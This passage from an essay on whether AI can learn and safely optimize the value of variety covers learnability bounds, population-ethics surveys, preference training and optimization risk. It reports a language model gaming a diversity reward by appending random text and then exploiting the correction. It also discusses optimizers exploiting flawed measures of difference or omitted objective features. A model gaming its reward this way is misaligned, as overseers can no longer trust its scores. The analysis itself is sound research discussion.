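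The weak guarantee is only partly due to this method. De Santi and colleagues also show that for rewards that mix the two patterns, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 minus the curvature of the supermodular part, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. When that curvature is 1, nothing is guaranteed. Suppose an agent earns nothing unless it completes all 20 of its tasks. Finishing the first 19 gives it no sign that it is on the right track. Diminishing returns are easier to learn from, because the first item of each kind earns a reward immediately.

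De Santi and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 400 squares, including a task that rewarded both broad coverage and particular combinations of places. The method clearly outperformed planning on stand-alone values, even where the curvature was 1 and it had no theoretical guarantee. In simpler cases without randomness, they could compute the best possible result, and their method matched it or came close. Nobody could run that check on a problem the size of a civilisation, because it would require finding the best possible arrangement, which is what makes the problem hard.

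## Can holistic preferences be learned from human judgements?

De Santi and colleagues tested their method on value functions they wrote themselves. Nobody knows how to write down what variety or friendship is worth in a whole future, so designers might prefer a system that learns this from human judgements. The number of judgements it needs depends on how freely the parts of a future can affect one another's value.

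Suppose a future may contain any of 20 kinds of good. If value is additive, a learner has to find 20 numbers, one for each kind. If pairs of goods can also enhance or spoil each other, it has to find another 190, one for each pair. If every combination can have a value of its own, it has to find 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, numbers. Someone who judged one combination every ten seconds would need about four months without a break to judge them all. With 40 kinds, this would take about 350,000 years.

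### Assumptions that make learning feasible

Since nobody can judge every combination, a learner has to assume something about the ones it hasn't seen. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, prove that assuming diminishing returns isn't enough to guarantee accurate estimates. In their model, the learner sees the values of some randomly chosen sets and must estimate the values of most others chosen the same way. Their method is accurate to within a factor of about √n for n items, and no efficient method can always do better than about n^(1/3). With a million items, those factors are 1,000 and 100. The limit on efficient methods holds even if the learner can choose which sets to ask about.

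The proof uses value functions in which an enormous number of sets can each have a high or low value without violating diminishing returns. A learner given the values of all but one of these sets still couldn't infer the last. Human values are probably more orderly than that. Balcan and Harvey also show that a simple method is accurate to within a constant factor if each item appears independently of the others and can add only a limited amount of value. But the method works because the values of randomly assembled sets cluster tightly around their average, so a learner can do well without identifying what makes a rare set exceptionally good.

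People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) therefore studies learners that see only comparisons. The table applies its results to 20 kinds of good and an error rate of 10 per cent. The last column gives a number of example sets that is enough for learning, not the smallest such number, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

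| What the learner assumes | Gap in value it needs to predict reliably | Example sets |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | one set worth about 4.5 times the other | 20,000 |
| Diminishing returns with curvature 0.3 | 1.4 times | 20,000 |
| Only pairs of goods interact | any difference | 40,000 |
| Value is a coverage function | 1.1 times | 800 million |

The formula that adds a value for each friendship to the sum of everyone's welfare involves only pairs, so a learner could fit it with a manageable number of examples. Yan Ying's soup, in which four ingredients affect one another, would take about 16 million examples. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) proves a more encouraging result for bounded functions in which only a few items interact at once: if the examples are uniformly random, the number required grows only with the logarithm of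 the number of items. But if the permitted error is 0.1, that number grows at least tenfold each time the number of items that can interact increases by one.

Variety doesn't fit the assumption that only a few things interact, because whether one life adds a new kind to the world depends on every other life of that kind. But the number of distinct kinds is a coverage function, which measures how much a collection covers, such as how many kinds of life a set of planets supports. That structure makes it learnable in principle, though 800 million examples is far more than people could judge carefully. Engineers often manage with less than the theory requires. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that learned submodular functions perform better than hand-made ones, although the learning methods aren't claimed to recover any true function.

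### Good predictions can still miss the best future

A learner that predicts most values accurately may still be unable to find the best option. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015), Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer prove this for coverage functions. Random examples are enough to learn these functions, and a greedy method that can look up the value of any set is guaranteed to find one worth at least 63% of the best. But no method limited to a feasible number of random examples can guarantee any fixed share of the best value, however much computing power it has.

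The earlier civilisation, which wants its few planets to support as many kinds of life as possible, can illustrate the proof. Each good planet supports different kinds of life, while bad planets overlap so much that settling many of them adds little. A large enough group of "masking" planets supports every kind. In small random sets, good and bad planets seem equally valuable. Large random sets contain so many masking planets that neither good nor bad ones add anything. Only a set with many good planets and few masking ones would reveal the difference, and random sampling almost never produces one.

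The learner can do better if each planet adds nearly as much to a large set as it would alone. With a curvature of 0.3, Balkanski and colleagues guarantee about 49% of the best value. A learner could also choose which sets to ask about, instead of relying on random examples. For an AI system learning what makes a good future, this would mean asking people about futures very unlike the present and trusting their answers.

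### Where does value level off?

The Saturation View shows how much can depend on those answers. With k = 10, its softer function, which counts near-duplicates almost fully until they are extremely numerous, is

φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10),

where x is the quantity of one kind of experience, on a scale where the most it can contribute is 1. If near-duplicates never lost value, φ(x) would simply equal x. The table gives the amount by which it falls short.

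| x | Shortfall from a straight line |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 part in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | about 1 part in 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 50% |

Human judgements are far too imprecise to detect the early shortfalls. If each judgement has a typical error of 10%, averaging a million independent judgements reduces the error to one part in 10,000, which is barely small enough to detect the curve halfway to the limit. Detecting it a tenth of the way there would take 10²⁰ judgements.

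Suppose two people accept soft saturation for whole lives, but one thinks value levels off at about 10¹² near-identical lives and the other at about 10³⁶. Even if the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived had all led the same life, their estimates of the total value would differ by only one part in 100 billion, so they would make the same choice in practically every situation humanity has faced. But if a civilisation created 10³⁰ copies of one excellent life, the first person would value them about as much as 10¹² such lives, while the second would give nearly full value to all 10³⁰. A learner can't tell from judgements about ordinary situations which of them is right. The hard cases in Balkanski and colleagues' proof are similar, with functions that agree on small sets but differ on large ones.

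A learner could assume a formula that bends sooner. With φ(x) = x/(1 + x), value is already 1% below the straight line at x = 0.01, so careful judgements at that scale would reveal the limit if value followed this formula at all larger scales. Ordinary judgements can't confirm that it does. A learner that chose the simplest formula that fits the evidence would probably choose a straight line, on which near-duplicates never lose value.

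### Judgements about enormous populations

In one of nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two imaginary civilisations that differed only in size, one ten times as large as the other. Some participants compared happy civilisations and others unhappy ones, and everyone also compared civilisations whose people were neither. The researchers told them there would be plenty of planets and no overpopulation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where an average above 4 favours the larger civilisation.

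| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Most of the decline in the first row seems to reflect a dislike of very large civilisations, regardless of how happy their people are, because the score for neutral civilisations falls by 1.17 points, almost as much as the 1.41 for happy ones. A learner that took the row at face value would instead conclude that adding happy people eventually makes a civilisation worse. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, despite what the researchers had told them. It is harder to explain why the median participant, when asked for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation, said 100 rather than 0.

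People also respond weakly to large numbers in general. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Some may have believed that helping more birds adds little value, but it is much more likely that all three numbers sounded large. Either explanation would produce the same answers, so a system trained on such answers could treat people's difficulty with large numbers as a considered view about where value levels off.

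Some of the judgements do look holistic. In another experiment, with 369 participants, adding one happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding the same person to a world of ten billion neutral people scored 4.74. Ratings of the addition therefore depended on people it did not affect. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants were partly judging average happiness, which one person changes far more in an empty world. Attention to averages even led participants to prefer adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. People gave more weight to total happiness when prompted to reflect. The survey can't settle whether the system should learn from people's first answers or their later ones, so a designer would have to decide.

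The framing of the choice also matters. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public. In it, 69% preferred two million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, even though the larger population would have 24 times as many total years of life. But once lives reached about 150 years, respondents began to prefer adding people to making lives longer still.

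None of these surveys varied how much the people in a population resembled one another, which a test of MacAskill's claim requires. *Population ethics and the value of variety* informally compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different. The writer finds the second group more valuable and expects many others to agree, but this is one person's intuition. One result from Caviola and colleagues bears on MacAskill's argument from a single varied life to a varied population. In a study of 474 people, those asked about a population said that about 76% of its members had to be happy for its existence to be a good thing, while those asked about individual lives said that people had to be happy about 75% of the time. So people seem to balance happiness and suffering across a population much as they do within a life, but they may not treat variety in the same way.

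### Do people overvalue variety?

People often choose more variety than they turn out to want. In 1990, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson let students choose from six snacks for three weekly classes. When they chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with only 9% when they chose each week's snack on the day.

Daniel Read and George Loewenstein named this pattern "diversification bias" in 1995 and tested it on children collecting sweets at Halloween. Children who chose two chocolate bars at a house offering two kinds all took one of each. Of those who chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 48% ended up with both kinds. The bars went into the same bag either way, so the children's reasons for wanting a mixture should have been the same. Read and Loewenstein proposed that people who choose several things at once treat them as a single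 package and underestimate how much time will pass between using one and using the next.

A student who doesn't know what she will want in three weeks has reason to choose a mixture in advance. But the results weaken MacAskill's argument from the very long life, because he asks people to choose all its experiences at once, and people choose the most variety when they choose that way. Someone who chose each experience as it came might pick the best one far more often. Even a person who accepts that repetition would never bore them may choose a mixture out of habit.

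Designers can ask people to judge whole collections, but their answers may exaggerate the value of variety. The alternative is to have people judge one item at a time, without knowing what else exists, but then their answers can't reflect the value of variety.

### What happens when people rate one answer at a time

Developers of language models usually take the second approach, training a reward model on people's comparisons of individual answers. Subramani and colleagues observe that many methods for learning rewards assume that the goal has a Markov form. A model that gives the same good answer a thousand times therefore receives the same high reward each time.

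Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result follows Cross and colleagues' formula for an optimizer, p(x)·e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the reward model's score and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and score 1.0 and 0.9. With k = 10, the higher-scoring one appears 73% of the time, and with k = 50, more than 99% of the time. A small difference in score can remove nearly all the variety, even if every rater would have liked to see both answers.

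In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues measured how alike different models' answers had become. They asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Ratings of single answers can explain why one model repeats itself, but similarity across models probably also comes from shared training data. Raters' preferences contribute as well. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on their ratings pushes a model towards its most typical answers.

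Some of the lost variety is easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues asked models to produce several answers at once and give a probability for each, which made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when they were asked directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, instead compares a group of answers to each request and trains the model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer to a common, low-quality one. This made the characters it invented 45.6% more diverse and its stories 74.6% more diverse, with little change in quality.

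These results show that training can reward variety within a group of answers, but not that a system can learn how much variety is worth, because the researchers chose how to measure difference and how to balance it against quality. Also, most people who want varied stories want them for practical reasons, such as being able to choose one they like. A system could fully satisfy that wish without treating variety as good in itself.

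### Confusing means with ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a general problem with learning rewards from people. They judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, so a system trained on these judgements may learn to pursue a useful step for its own sake.

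They show with a small example how badly this can turn out. An agent starts in a waiting state, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. Once it leaves, it goes through a preparatory step with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to waiting. Say the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the goal's reward is 20. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. But suppose people approve of the preparatory step because it is progress, and the system learns a reward of +1 for it. Under the learned reward, staying in that step forever earns 1 per step, while moving on earns only about 0.21. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

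Marklund and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the standard method can learn how promising each position is instead of how good it is to be there. This happens when people compare single steps and favour whichever leads to a more promising position. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed at the top indefinitely.

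People's approval does not always mislead in this way. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on judgements that reflect how an action compares with the best available one. A learner that recovered those comparisons exactly would find the right policy, but one that recovered them only approximately did poorly in experiments.

This confusion is especially likely with variety because variety is so often useful. Suppose a country tries ten kinds of school to find out which work best, and people approve. A system that wrongly inferred from this approval that people value variety for its own sake might keep all ten kinds going after the results were in, including those that failed their pupils. Conversely, if people do value variety partly for its own sake, but the system attributes all their approval to its usefulness, it might copy the best school everywhere as soon as it had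 identified one.

More data of the same kind won't show which error the system is making. Suppose people's approval of a varied option is always 3 points higher than of a uniform one. That could be 3 points for usefulness and none for final value, or 1 for usefulness and 2 for final value. If usefulness and final value always occur together in the same proportion, every observation fits both explanations. To separate them, we need cases where variety has no further use, such as MacAskill's comparison between Variety and Homogeneity, but Paolo Lammens thinks we can't really imagine these cases.

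Marklund and colleagues' theorem about severe failure covers only their small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some useful but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in. The failing schools could meet both conditions if keeping them open were easy and the benefits of a good education were slow to arrive. Variety that required no sacrifice from anyone would not meet them, and a system that wrongly treated it as an end in itself would do little harm.

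### Asking people for their reasons

One way to tell means from ends is to ask people why they want something. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rankings of options leave out these reasons. A ranking can record that someone prefers honesty to deceit, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. It also treats an addiction and a deeply held commitment alike if both lead to the same choices. Describing values in ordinary text avoids some of these problems, but Edelman and colleagues think that text without an agreed structure is too vague to guide a system reliably in new situations.

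Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a person cares about, the reasons for it, and its connections to other values. Such models should separate values from passing tastes, represent values that people share, and carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. For example, an assistant whose user asks about health might learn that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They add that learning from preferences already depends on assumptions about value, because somebody has to choose which of infinitely many possible comparisons to ask about.

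People's reasons could help a system learn how they value variety. Someone who says that different schools are worth having only until we know which is best is treating variety as a means, which no number of approving votes would reveal. Reasons can also apply at scales that nobody has experienced. Someone who thinks that a copy matters as much as an original, because somebody lives each life, has a reason to deny that near-duplicates lose value at any scale. Someone who thinks that a good world should realise as many wonderful things as possible has a reason to expect value to level off as the population grows, even if they have never considered a population of 10³⁰.

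But the second person's reason doesn't imply a number, so a system would still have to guess whether value levels off at 10¹² copies or 10³⁶. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. A student who picks three different snacks could sincerely say that she likes variety and then choose the same snack every week. And a thick model needs rules about what can count as a value, so its designers could include or exclude variety before anyone had answered a question.

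Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Testing it on variety would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to compare varied and uniform worlds, record their reasons, and then change the case so that those reasons no longer applied. If people who had preferred variety for its usefulness stopped preferring it once it had no use, researchers could have predicted that change from the recorded reasons but not from the original choices alone.

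## What could go wrong if a powerful AI optimized such a value?

A system that learns values from people could pick up almost all of them and still miss the dislike of repetition. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that this omission alone could make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a mind that has every other human value and replays one highly optimized experience for as long as it can. In another case, the mind doesn't value truth, so it fills the future with the feeling of discovery while nobody discovers anything.

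Yudkowsky thinks that boredom, in the sense of wanting a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, is a product of human evolution, and that most possible minds would lack it. Any intelligent mind has to try new things to find out which are best, but he argues that an efficient optimizer explores only while searching is worthwhile, and then repeats the best thing it has found. A mind with a million hours might spend a thousand of them searching and the other 999,000 on a single experience.

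Katja Grace doubts that value is this fragile. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she points out that such examples involve someone who writes out a list of human values and leaves one off, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Software trained on many pictures of faces makes smaller mistakes, and most of what it produces looks like a face. A system trained on many examples of people flourishing might similarly get everything slightly wrong without leaving anything out. Grace also thinks a lot depends on how quickly AI systems gain influence. If they gain it slowly, people can keep correcting them, much as law and social pressure now restrain companies whose aims differ from the public's.

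Grace's face analogy fits a system that imitates better than it fits one that optimizes. An imitator produces a typical face, while an optimizer searches all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, which may be something no person would recognise. A commenter on her post expects any maximizer to find "bugs" of this kind in its model of morality. A system can also fail to learn a value at all. For example, it may not learn that people value variety if they rate one answer at a time.

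### How narrow is the target?

On the Saturation View, a future can be joyful and highly diverse and still miss most of the value it could have had. In his replies to comments on the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of a civilisation with a wide range of lives of human origin or inspiration, but none that resemble an alien's or an AI's. If human-like lives can provide at most 1 per cent of the possible value, adding more of them cannot raise the total above that limit.

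MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general case in Forethought's *Better Futures*. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best future we could feasibly reach is worth 1. One very low factor then makes the total value very low. If four factors are at 1 and diversity is at 0.01, the five average about 0.8, but their product is 0.01. In a simple model with five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

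These fractions describe which gambles are worth taking, so an AI that maximizes expected value would exchange a guaranteed future worth 0.01 of the best feasible one, however happy its inhabitants, for a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future. That is a reason to doubt the values assigned to these futures before accepting the gamble, because whoever assigns them decides how much value lies beyond human-like lives.

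A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if someone aims for it. *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay in the same series, points out that few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. An AI with the right objective would also aim for its target, but if the objective were mistaken, the same ability would let it hit the wrong target just as precisely.

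### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives an example in which diversity is one of the features omitted from the system's objective. A website recommends content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement. The figures below follow this setup, with illustrative starting scores and a minimum of 0 for each score.

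| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because revenue and engagement started so low, but it eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every feature its objective omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted feature a little further to raise one that the objective includes. They also prove that if an omitted feature can fall far enough, true value eventually drops below any given level. This second result assumes that people's losses from extreme trade-offs eventually exceed their gains, but it holds even when the objective omits only one feature.

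A civilisation of digital minds with the least possible variety would be a monoculture. But the theorem applies only where variety competes for resources. If varied lives required no extra resources, an optimizer indifferent to variety would have no reason to remove it.

### Trivial variation

Designers who include variety in the objective need a measure of difference, and an optimizer can exploit errors in that measure. If an objective counts every distinct experience in full and gives exact copies no value, a civilisation could find the best experience and then vary a trivial background detail. Twenty-five books can stand on a shelf in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders. That number of people could live through the same blissful afternoon, each beside a slightly different bookshelf, and the objective would count every afternoon in full. MacAskill recognised, when he rejected this approach, that the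 result is hardly better than the monoculture that variety was supposed to prevent.

The Saturation View avoids this result by treating near-duplicates alike, so it depends on a measure of how similar lives are. Suppose a civilisation can produce 1,000 units of welfare, and x units of one kind of life are worth x/(1 + x), so each further unit of the same kind adds less value. If a faulty measure counts lives that differ only in how a bookshelf is arranged as different kinds, an AI could avoid these diminishing returns by producing nearly identical lives with the books rearranged.

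| Future | Score on the faulty measure | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of life, with identical bookshelves | 1 | 1 |
| Ten very different kinds, 100 units each | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| One kind of life, with 1,000 different bookshelves | 500 | 1 |

If people compared only the first two futures, they would not notice a fault, but a powerful optimizer would find the third. The opposite error is also possible. A measure that did not distinguish between two religions or two kinds of music would give a civilisation no reason to keep both.

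Researchers have already seen a language model exploit a measure of difference. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to give answers that were both good and varied. Their method represents the meaning of each answer as an arrow in a high-dimensional space and rewards a group of answers for the volume its arrows span. For two arrows of length 1 with similarity s, the square of this volume is 1 − s², so two identical answers score 0.

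They chose volume because a simpler measure, the average distance between answers, has the known flaw of scoring two clusters of duplicates above evenly spaced answers. For four answers on a line from 0 to 10, the average distance is about 6.7 if two are at each end, but only 5.6 if they are evenly spaced. When Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit, the one trained on average distance mostly named two cities, while the one trained on volume named many more.

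The model could raise its volume-based diversity score by adding random text. It did this on mathematics problems, after giving the right answer, when the only other reward was for correctness. Chen and colleagues tried a correction based on similarity, but the model exploited that too, so they eventually used a reward model to judge the quality of the answers.

Later methods include defences against this. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, caps the reward for diversity and gives it only for correct answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in answers above a quality threshold, and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. A quality threshold would not help with the bookshelves, though, because every one of those afternoons is excellent. The problem is what counts as different, and penalties for known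 tricks do not prevent unknown ones.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is less worried about AI systems that pursue a goal regardless of human values. He agrees that nobody can write down a complete utility function, but argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from and have no drives of their own. He adds that no physically possible computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, which in his view rules out the usual stories about a perfect maximizer. But a system can do damage with a crude utility function. The model that added random text had also learned from human writing, and further training on a faulty score still changed its behavior.

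### Limits on value

A ceiling on total value rules out fanaticism, which is an advantage over maximizing total welfare. But it does little to protect a good future that lies far below the ceiling, as the gamble with a 98 per cent chance of extinction shows. The protection also depends on what the ceiling covers. Forethought points out that if it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains a great many civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range even a flattening curve is almost straight, so the system would behave much as if value had no limit.

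If good and bad count separately, a ceiling on value low enough for humanity to approach makes the value of a future very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose a utopia around one star is worth half the maximum, and suffering has a limit of the same size. A civilisation then fills 10²² stars with equally good lives, except for one star where the lives are as bad as the others are good. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so the civilisation is worth no more than the single utopia. In a universe already full of suffering, the same formula makes additional suffering count for almost nothing.

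### Many optimizers and one pattern

The task of maximizing total welfare is easy to divide among several AI systems. If each maximizes welfare in its own region without affecting the others, together they maximize the total. But if each maximizes variety in its own region, they may not maximize variety overall. Suppose ten systems each run a distant settlement with room for ten kinds of life, chosen from a list of 1,000. If they all choose the same ten best kinds, every settlement is varied but the civilization as a whole has only ten kinds. If they divide the list between them, it has 100.

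The systems may be too far apart to consult one another, but they could each choose ten kinds at random, which would give the civilisation about 96 kinds on average. This works only if the kinds are about equally good and the systems choose from the same list. If a few kinds are much better than the rest, the systems have to decide how many settlements should have them, and that depends on what the other systems have already done.

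Cosmos Institute doubts that any planner could have the knowledge needed to optimize such a value, because what people know about worthwhile lives is scattered among them and exists partly in the act of living. An AI might gather far more of this knowledge than a human government could. But the objection is stronger when the value of each life depends on all the others, since ignorance about lives in one region then leads to mistakes everywhere else.

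Valuing a pattern can also conflict with people's interests. Suppose three people live in a way that nobody else does, each at welfare 1, and each could reach 2 by joining a million others who live in a common way. If each way of life is worth x/(1 + x), where x is the total welfare of the people living it, the three contribute 0.75 where they are and would add almost nothing by moving. An AI maximizing this value would have a reason to keep them where they are. Regan's complaint about sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole would then apply to people as well as deer. Soft saturation would again only postpone the problem until populations were vast. Maximizing total welfare can also require sacrificing one person for others, but it never counts against a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

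### Rights, revision and restraint

A right to choose one's own way of life would let the three people leave, whatever that did to the pattern. Designers could impose such rights as limits on what the system may do, instead of adding them to the value it maximizes, so the system could follow them without measuring the variety of the universe. But an AI that may not force anyone into an unusual life could still create people who want one, and the future might consist of what Forethought calls "happy engineered drones". The limits would therefore also have to cover which minds the system may create, but it is much less clear whose rights are at stake there.

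Another option is to limit the optimizer's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an untrained robot, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary objective and might rearrange the whole world into something worthless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results.

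The website example shows why the right amount of optimization is hard to find. Stopping partway would have been best, at a true value of 20, but the designers could see only revenue and engagement, which were still rising. The other two features would have shown that they should stop, but the designers had found them too difficult to measure.

Designers can also revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who regularly update the list of features in the objective can, in theory, gain from the system, even on pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between updates. But this requires each step to leave later changes possible. Forethought expects the first waves of space settlement to claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available, which would leave little to use differently later. Creating people is also hard to undo. A civilisation that regretted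 making 10³⁰ copies of one person could stop making more, but the existing copies would have as much claim to go on living as anyone else.

A single faulty measure of difference is less dangerous if designers use several measures and combine them carefully. Suppose they average three measures, and only the faulty one counts bookshelves. The future with 1,000 bookshelves scores 500, 1 and 1, an average of about 167, while the future with ten kinds of life scores 9.9 on each. The bookshelf future wins because the faulty measure produces bigger numbers. If designers rescale each measure so that the better of the two futures scores 1, the varied future wins by about 0.67 to 0.40. If they judge each future by its lowest original score, it wins by 9.9 to 1. Neither method helps if all three measures share a flaw, and a strong optimizer will tend to find such flaws.

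### Variety as a moral public good

The remaining safeguard is not to let any system optimize the pattern. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that we should choose good institutions for the far future instead of a best outcome. They favour individual rights and markets governed by democracies. Prices reveal knowledge that people couldn't put into words for a planner, and elections help to correct mistakes and let people who disagree live together. Goldstein and Salib think writers who see a narrow path to a good future underestimate these forces, as Marx did when he predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. They admit that the institutions would need redesigning, since someone could copy AI voters in huge numbers.

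Free choice does not guarantee variety, because people who all prefer a varied world may still each choose the same best life. Variety would then be a moral public good, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

In the essay's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each cares a thousand times more about a private project, such as simulations of themselves, than about using the same resources for something everyone values. If that shared good is variety, one galaxy devoted to it is worth 1 to every person, while one devoted to a private project is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else.

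| What people do | Value to each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone pursues a private project | 1,000 |
| Everyone contributes to variety | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else contributes and one person does not | 1,000,999 to that person |

Everyone gains a thousandfold if all contribute to the shared good, but each person does slightly better by leaving it to the others. Forethought doubts that voluntary agreements would solve this, partly because people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid contributing. It favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. A single ruler with the same preferences would devote all the galaxies to a private project.

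Taxes could pay for new kinds of communities without making anyone live in them, which respects the rights of the three people who want to leave. This arrangement still needs a definition of variety. A company paid for each new kind of life would have a reason to offer the cheapest variation that qualified, so the bookshelf problem would recur as a form of fraud. Voters and courts could change the rule when they noticed. The arrangement also depends on people's preferences. If people always spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, coordination won't make them spend more, and if few people value variety for its own sake, voters won't support it.

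### What an additive target would also need

An AI that maximized total welfare would need most of the same safeguards. Heylighen recounts Yudkowsky's example of a program meant to maximize human happiness, which it measures by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. An AI could exploit a measure of welfare as easily as a measure of variety, and designers would have the same reasons to use several measures, revise them and restrain the optimizer. People would need rights that protect them from being harmed for the benefit of others.

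In one respect, restraint would matter even more for a system with an additive objective, because it would always have a reason to take more. Forethought calculates that, on an additive view, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value the reachable universe could offer. A system that valued variety under a ceiling might eventually have little left to gain.

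Total welfare can be a moral public good too, and people who care about it only a little would be just as tempted to let others pay. But their contributions add up, so a donor can fund the best life available without knowing what others have funded. Someone who wants to add variety has to know what already exists and what counts as different from it.
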